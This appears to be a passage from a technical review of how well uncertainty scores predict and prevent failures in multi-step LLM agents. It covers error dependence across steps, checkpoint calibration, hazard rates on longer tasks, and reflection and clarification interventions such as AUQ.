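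A label for the whole run also can't show whether a method found the step that caused the failure. SAUP might rank a failed run as highly uncertain because of an uncertain but harmless search, and its AUROC would be the same as if it had found the mistake. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn. They argue that researchers should also test whether a score reflects the difficulty of a task and whether several actions would have been acceptable.

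Most of the results above come from scoring finished runs, when it is too late to prevent a failure. *From Sequence to Structure* tested incomplete runs of MiniMax-M2.7 on GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2 by hiding every step after a certain point. RUPA predicted the outcome better than the other methods, especially when only a small or moderate part of the run was visible. Bouchard and Chauhan had less success with a test that an overseer could apply during a run. They stopped GPT-4o mini at each step of its airline runs, sampled five possible next actions and measured how often these matched the action it had taken. The best version had an AUROC of 0.588 on only 12 successful and 38 failed runs.

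## Measurements on recorded trajectories: how step errors depend on each other

Testing whether errors at different steps are connected requires knowing which steps were right, but most agent benchmarks grade only the final result. Lin and colleagues got step labels in two experiments, one with chains of separate questions and one with simulated household tasks. A third experiment, on HotpotQA, tracks an agent's stated confidence during a run. The three experiments cover four models and runs of up to 50 steps.

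### Chains of unrelated questions

The first experiment used chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (general knowledge). Qwen2.5-32B answered the four questions either in one conversation or in a new conversation for each question. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. Each condition had 150 chains.

| Condition | Accuracy per question | Chains that succeeded | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
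|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one conversation | 0.782 | 0.420 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K, separate conversations | 0.792 | 0.380 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, one conversation | 0.740 | 0.293 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA, separate conversations | 0.730 | 0.287 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

Only the mathematics questions in one conversation had a correlation distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence of dependence, because four independent tests would produce at least one such result 19% of the time even if every true correlation were zero. For these questions, multiplying the accuracies at the four positions gives 0.372, which is 0.048 below the actual success rate.

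The other three results don't show that agents' errors are independent. No question depended on an earlier answer, so the errors could be linked only through the text of the conversation. Overconfidence mattered much more here. In the condition with a positive correlation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, twice the actual success rate.

### Household tasks with feedback

In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home. The simulator includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal from any situation. By default, Lin and colleagues count a step as correct if it doesn't increase the number of remaining steps. They analysed 512 runs of Qwen3.5-9B and 416 of Llama-3.1-8B. Both sets of runs cover the same 134 games, with three to four runs per game on average.

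Repeating each game matters because differences in difficulty can make errors look connected. In the earlier mixture of easy tasks, whose steps never fail, and hard tasks, whose steps each fail 10% of the time, no error causes another. Across all tasks, however, the outcomes of any two steps have a correlation of 0.05, and success at step 20 has a correlation of 0.20 with having made no earlier error. Lin and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between success at a step and having made no earlier error separately for each game, since every run of a game faces the same task.

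| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not moving away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| An action the simulator allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Moving closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Both models show clear positive dependence under the two stricter definitions. Under the default definition the correlation is small, and Llama's interval includes zero. About 96% of Llama's steps count as correct by that definition, which leaves few errors to correlate.

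Multiplying step accuracies underestimates how often Qwen avoids errors. The probability that it made no step away from the goal in its first 20 steps was 0.622, while the product of the step accuracies was 0.490. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.274 and 0.139. These figures combine all the games, so differences in difficulty account for part of the gap. Across games, the correlation under the default definition is 0.079, more than twice the value within games.

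A positive correlation between errors within a game doesn't prove that an early error caused a later one. If an agent decides at the start to look for a mug in the bedroom, that plan may cause wrong moves at both step 3 and step 8, and correcting the first would not prevent the second. Successful runs also end sooner, so the data on late steps come mostly from runs that are going badly.

Among runs with an error, the first error came 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models gave that action an average confidence of about 0.85. In about 60% of these runs, the remaining plan later returned to its length before the error, yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. The published totals imply success rates of about 78% and 71% for runs without an error. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agents spent undoing the error's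 effects. Harder games could also explain much of the difference, because the comparison doesn't hold the game fixed.

### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues also asked the agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Each answer is a checkpoint, which they pair with the run's final outcome. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), sorts the checkpoints into bins by stated probability and calculates

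TC-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of checkpoints in bin b and n is the total. It is the ordinary expected calibration error, applied to checkpoints from all stages of the runs together.

This pooling can hide large errors. Suppose an agent states a success probability of 0.6 at step 1 of 20 runs, and 14 of them succeed. Ten of the runs are still going at step 5, where the agent states 0.6 again, but only 4 of these ten succeed. The agent was underconfident by 0.10 at step 1 and overconfident by 0.20 at step 5. Of the 30 pooled checkpoints, 18 belong to successful runs, which is 60%, so TC-ECE is zero.

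The same thing happened to a lesser degree with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. The overall TC-ECE was 0.125, but the error changed sign during the runs.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated probability | Success rate | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
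| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

Most runs had finished by step 3, and those still going usually failed. The agent became less confident after that step, but not by enough to match the lower success rate. Recalibrating all the checkpoints together lowered TC-ECE to only 0.028, but the agent remained overconfident by 0.26 to 0.41 at steps 4 to 6.

Reporting the worst step's calibration error doesn't reliably solve the problem, because small groups look badly calibrated by chance. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent with the same group sizes, the worst step's error was typically 2.2 times the pooled error, compared with 2.3 times in the real data. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed difference at each step, as in the table.

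Overconfidence grew towards the end of the runs in all four combinations of model and task. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from underconfident by 0.117 over the first ten steps to overconfident by 0.420 over the last ten, while Llama's overconfidence rose from 0.301 to 0.832. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same HotpotQA questions, was overconfident by 0.245 early and 0.608 late, though the late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. In contrast, Qwen's and Llama's average confidence in single actions on ALFWorld was lower than the share of correct steps, even late in the runs, when they overestimated their chance of finishing the task.

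### Stated confidence against the step number

Runs that are still going at a late step tend to fail, so the step number alone can predict failure. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple model that uses only the step number and compared its predictions with the agents' stated probabilities of success.

| Test | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
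| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

Stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step number. On ALFWorld it was clearly worse at both ranking and calibration, and Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher at checkpoints in runs that failed. On HotpotQA with Qwen, the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini, runs were so short that the step number ranked them no better than guessing (0.495). Stated confidence ranked them better but was still badly calibrated.

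The product of step confidences had an AUROC of 0.732 for Qwen on ALFWorld, close to the step number's 0.755, perhaps because the product also depends on how long a run has lasted. Lin and colleagues did not test SAUP or UProp on these runs. A fair test of either score during a run would need the same baseline, limited to the steps taken so far. The total length of a run isn't known until the run ends, and using that length raised the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645.

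### Errors that follow errors

In many recorded runs, agents do worse after a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. When it used GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The rate may be lower after a failed edit simply because edits fail more often on difficult code.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* rules out task difficulty as an explanation by changing the model's history. In its main task, a model looks up a number at each turn and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

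Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors lowered their accuracy too. Since the researchers chose the errors, this shows that seeing past mistakes can cause new ones. But the Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

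*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that reasoning models, too, are less likely to get an item right when more of the earlier items in the same output are wrong. The models made these errors themselves, so harder problems could account for the result, and it doesn't contradict the experiment with altered histories.

Evidence from realistic agent tasks is rougher. The researchers who altered the histories also read annotated failures, looking for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. They acknowledge that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

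A single error can also persist without making the model less accurate. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records and number each one. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to one of the model's numbers in its history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. In the uncorrected runs, each later step correctly adds one but produces a wrong number, so whether these runs contain one error or many depends on how the steps are labeled.

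An agent's error can also remain in the files or databases it has changed. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated this effect from that of the error remaining in the agent's history. They paused agents at 319 points where a wrong value had been saved, then let another model continue. The model got 66% of the next few items right when given a note explaining the mistake, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share it got right from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still saved. Removing errors from the history is therefore safe only if someone also corrects their effects.

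In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without help. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, though the web records had no screenshots to confirm a recovery. These figures are evidence against treating every error as final, but as the ALFWorld runs show, an agent can correct an error and still fail the task.

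### Success rates on longer tasks

In 2025 Ord found that a constant hazard roughly fitted METR's data. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls with time if κ is smaller. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the estimate for every AI model was significantly below 1.

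If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, then with κ = 0.6 it would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard, but on only 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84%. The data don't determine the exact curve. METR's own curve fits slightly better, and its estimate of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is 20 times as long.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall, so Zhao looked within tasks, using repeated runs from two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. Zhao estimated the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs of a one-hour task both do. This length is two hours if the hazard is constant and shorter if it rises. For the most capable models, the median estimates were about 1.3 hours in the first release and 1.4 in the second.

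No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is less secure. Runs launched together may have similar outcomes for technical reasons, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The five most capable models in the first release all still had intervals entirely on the rising side, as did three of the five that could be tested in the second. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten most capable models in the second release had an interval entirely on that side. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which can't be verified from these data.

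Serval measured hazards directly by checking every step of the 400-step record task, in which the model had to number the records and flag any code it had seen before. Among runs with no earlier flagging error, the hazard of making one rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards, so earlier flagging errors can't explain the rise. Without any interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. In most of the late flagging errors, the model either reported a new code as old or missed a code from at least 150 steps earlier. It did not become worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The rise may come from the growing number of codes to remember, the longer history, or both.

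## Intervention experiments: does acting on the score prevent failures?

An agent can use an uncertainty score to choose among several attempts, revise a doubtful action, or ask for missing information. Success rates rose in most of the experiments below. But most of the gains could come from scoring the current step alone or from the extra computation, and few of the experiments isolate the effect of uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

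### Choosing among several attempts

The simplest approach is to make several attempts at a task and keep the one with the lowest uncertainty. Duan and colleagues tried this on AgentBench-OS with ten attempts per task. Choosing by uncertainty raised the success rate, and UProp raised it more than the single-step measures did. They plot the success rates without giving the numbers, so we can't say how many failures this prevented.

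They also don't compare UProp with a majority vote, which would pick the most common answer from the same ten generations. Suppose six runs report the right number of files in a directory and the other four report four different numbers. A random choice is right 60% of the time, but the vote is always right. A score that needs token probabilities and extra samples at every step should do better than this. (Some AgentBench-OS tasks ask the agent to change files instead of giving an answer, so a vote would have to compare the resulting file systems.)

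*From Sequence to Structure* applies the same idea to single steps. The agent samples several candidate actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest score. The table shows the resulting success rates, averaged over four models.

| How the agent chose each action | Terminal-Bench 2 | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.133 | 0.212 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.159 | 0.232 |
| Lowest SAUP score | 0.167 | 0.234 |
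| Lowest Tracer score | 0.180 | 0.250 |
| Lowest RUPA score | 0.225 | 0.280 |

RUPA had the highest success rate in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Entropy, which scores only the current action, achieved a little under a third of RUPA's gain over random choice.

SAUP did hardly better than entropy, probably because earlier steps don't affect which candidate it chooses. All the candidates at a step have the same history, so the earlier steps add the same amount to each candidate's score. The candidate with the lowest SAUP score is therefore the one with the lowest weighted uncertainty at the current step.

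In RUPA, earlier steps can affect which action the agent picks, because each candidate action has its own links to them. Suppose a search with an uncertainty of 0.6 returned a page with an uncertainty of zero, and the agent can either repeat the search or try something new. The repeated search links to the first search with a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and to the page with a weight of 0.75, so it inherits a weighted average uncertainty of 0.30. If the new action links only to the page, it inherits zero. RUPA multiplies the inherited average by 0.7, which adds 0.21 to the repeated search's score. The agent therefore picks the new action unless that action's own uncertainty is much higher.

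The comparison lacks two useful controls. One is a rule that rejects repeated actions, which might produce much of the same benefit without any propagation. The other is a majority vote among the candidate actions, which would show whether the agent needs an uncertainty score at all. The paper also doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of candidates for this test. RUPA's developers replaced its links with random ones when they tested failure prediction, and doing the same here would show whether the links improve the choice of actions.

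### Reflecting when confidence is low

Choosing among samples can't help if all of them are bad. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, instead have the agent reconsider an action before carrying it out. Their method, AUQ, was one of the baselines in LProp's tests. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of its doubts. AUQ uses these in two ways:

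- It keeps the confidence and explanation in the agent's history, where later steps can refer to them.
- If the confidence is below a threshold, by default 0.85, the agent gets its own explanation back with an instruction to address those doubts.

The agent reflects three times in parallel, with up to three rounds of revision each. AUQ scores each proposed action by adding the confidences of the reflections that chose it and dividing by three. If two reflections choose to search a shelf with confidence 0.7 each and one chooses to examine a desk with confidence 0.95, searching the shelf scores 0.47 and examining the desk scores 0.32, so AUQ selects the shelf.

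In one recorded ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk, but the lamp was elsewhere. An ordinary ReAct agent spent the rest of its 50 steps looking at the desk and moving the bowl. The AUQ agent also began by looking at the desk repeatedly, with a confidence of 0.8, but it explained that the lamp was missing and that looking again was unlikely to help. After reflecting, it searched other furniture and finished the task within ten steps. The ReAct agent's confidence at the same point was also 0.8, but its program did not use the score.

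Zhang and colleagues justify the method with the product rule, but they apply the threshold only to the current confidence. If they applied it to the product of all confidences so far, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 at every step would reflect from the second step onwards, because 0.9² is 0.81. Earlier uncertainty can affect the decision to reflect only if reading about it changes the confidence the agent states now.

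### AUQ's gains and its ablations

The main tests used 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 WebShop tasks. The baselines were ReAct, checking every action, taking a majority vote over six samples at each step, and Reflexion, which learns from two failed attempts before its third.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflexion, third attempt | 67.9% | 30.7% |
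| Check at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of AUQ's gain comes from reflection. Storing confidence in memory added three successes on each benchmark when used alone, and two on ALFWorld and six on WebShop when added to reflection. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

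Full AUQ also outperformed the majority vote, by about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop. Each difference is about one standard error if we treat the runs as independent, so this is weak evidence that AUQ is better than voting. AUQ may still be preferable because it uses fewer samples.

The amount of computation it needs depends on the threshold. In a separate test in which the agent saw its full history, 36% of steps triggered reflection at a threshold of 0.85, and 77% did so at 0.90. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, then fell to 90.0% at a threshold of 0.95. The reported number of model calls almost equals the number of steps that triggered reflection, so it appears to count each reflection as one call. Since each reflection generates at least three responses, the method actually generates at least 2.1 responses per step at 0.85 and 3.3 at 0.90, compared with six for the majority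 vote.

Shorter runs offset some of this extra computation. On tasks that both agents solved, AUQ averaged 13.7 steps and ReAct averaged 16.2.

None of the baselines triggers the same number of reflections at random steps, which would test whether low confidence identifies the right moments to reflect. The check at every step is a poor substitute because it doesn't generate three alternatives or use the agent's explanation. A random control is especially important at a threshold of 0.90, where the agent reflects on most steps.

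Zhang and colleagues also applied the rule to research reports. The agent states its confidence in a research plan and revises the plan if that confidence is below 0.95. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average report score rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100, though the same model also graded the reports. The agent decides whether to revise the plan before it starts searching, so the gain doesn't depend on uncertainty from earlier searches.

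### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

Compared task by task with ReAct on ALFWorld, AUQ succeeded on 20 tasks that ReAct failed and failed on 5 that ReAct completed. If either method were equally likely to win each of these 25 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The paper describes the two groups as 14.3% of ReAct's failures and 3.6% of its successes, but these are percentages of all 140 tasks. AUQ rescued 39% of the failures and spoiled 6% of the successes. (Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.)

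The formula in *The Intervention Paradox* gives the failure rate below which this exchange stops being worthwhile. With a rescue rate of 0.39 and a spoiling rate of 0.06, reflection helps only if the agent would otherwise fail on more than about 13% of tasks. ReAct failed on 36% of these tasks, well above that threshold. A more capable agent's failure rate could fall below it, although its rescue and spoiling rates would probably differ too.

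Reflection can cause a run to fail. In one case, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was low enough to trigger reflection. The reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

Reflection can also make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. In the threshold tests, confidence rose after more than 90% of reflections, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. AUQ replaces the old confidence in memory with the new one, so unwarranted confidence may carry over to later steps.

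### A separate test of confidence in memory

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tests AUQ's memory more cleanly. It compares two agents that both state their confidence at every step, but only one keeps the past values and explanations in its history. The table gives their success rates on the standard versions of two benchmarks.

| Model | ALFWorld, not kept | ALFWorld, kept | WebShop, not kept | WebShop, kept |
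|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% | 68.5% | 31.9% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 72.9% | 70.8% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% | 70.9% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% | 38.9% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 8.9% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.1 gained about ten percentage points on each benchmark, but the other four models did worse on ALFWorld. Across all five models and five benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.8%. With at most 100 tasks for each model on each benchmark, the standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so the drop doesn't show that memory is harmful. The results suggest that carrying stated confidence forward has no general benefit, though it may help particular models.

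### Using tools and asking the user

A search or a question can give the agent new facts, which revising an action doesn't. In January 2024, Han, Buntine and Shareghi introduced the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (UALA), an early example of an agent that seeks information when it is uncertain. The model first tries to answer without tools, and calls one only if its uncertainty about that answer is too high. UALA answered more questions correctly than ReAct while making fewer tool calls. This supports using uncertainty to decide when to act, but UALA only considers the uncertainty of a single answer, so the result isn't evidence that propagating uncertainty across steps helps.

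An agent can search for a missing fact, but it usually has to ask the user which colour of shirt they want. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step. The first, action confidence, is how confident the agent is that its chosen action will help. The second, request uncertainty, is how much the user has left unspecified, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If request uncertainty is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

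The study tests this rule on versions of ALFWorld and WebShop in which about half the requests are deliberately vague. A shopping request might omit the colour or material, and a household task might omit the object or its destination. If the agent asks about a vague request, it receives the full version. The comparison agents are also told to ask when a request is ambiguous, but they report only action confidence and have no numerical rule for when to ask.

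The next table averages the results over the same five models. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask a question. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague requests with the share of vague requests on which the agent asked a question.

| Benchmark and measure | Confidence not kept | Confidence kept | Request uncertainty added |
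|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| WebShop, accuracy | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |

Adding request uncertainty clearly improved the F1 score, but F1 is a lenient measure here because an agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, slightly below the new method on ALFWorld and well above it on WebShop. Accuracy is more informative, and by that measure the agents could tell vague requests from clear ones better than chance on ALFWorld but not on WebShop.

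Better decisions about when to ask didn't lead to more completed tasks. The average success rate on ALFWorld fell because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's rate dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%, while the other four models gained an average of three percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp asked clarifying questions on 93% of the vague requests, but also on roughly 65% of the clear ones.

The study suggests that the longer instructions can also distract agents from the task. When only the new method failed, the agent had often written at length about whether the request was complete and little about its next action. On REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites with no added vagueness, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 32.1% of tasks when it stated only its confidence and 19.2% when it also assessed the request.

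Keeping past confidence values in the history may have helped a little. The F1 score rose by 0.11 on ALFWorld and 0.03 on WebShop, although accuracy on WebShop fell. The larger improvement came with the request assessment, which an agent can often make at the first step, before there is any uncertainty to propagate. Running the same two-number prompt without keeping past values would isolate the effect of memory. Using the same instructions with a yes-or-no question would show whether the number itself matters.

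### A direct test of propagation

To test whether propagating uncertainty prevents failures, an experimenter could compare two triggers for the same intervention. One would use only the current step's uncertainty, and the other would use a propagated score such as RUPA's. The experimenter would set the thresholds so that both triggers intervene equally often, and would keep the reflection prompt and number of samples the same. Otherwise, a more sensitive trigger could do better because it uses more computation.

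The two triggers will often select the same steps, so comparing them requires steps that only one selects. The experimenter could replay the agent to each of these steps, as in *Calibration Is Not Control*, and randomly assign whether to intervene. If propagation is useful, intervening should raise the success rate more at the steps that only the propagated score selects than at those that only the other trigger selects.

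A third trigger could compute the score from random numbers, to check whether the real score contains information about risk beyond the length of the run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* includes a control of this kind for failure prediction. On ALFWorld, it replaced the stated confidences with random numbers and combined them by the product rule's geometric mean. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs were longer.

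Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% with 80% power would take about 385 independent runs with the intervention and 385 without it. Only runs paused at steps where the triggers disagree would count. By comparison, AUQ's main tests used 140 tasks per benchmark.
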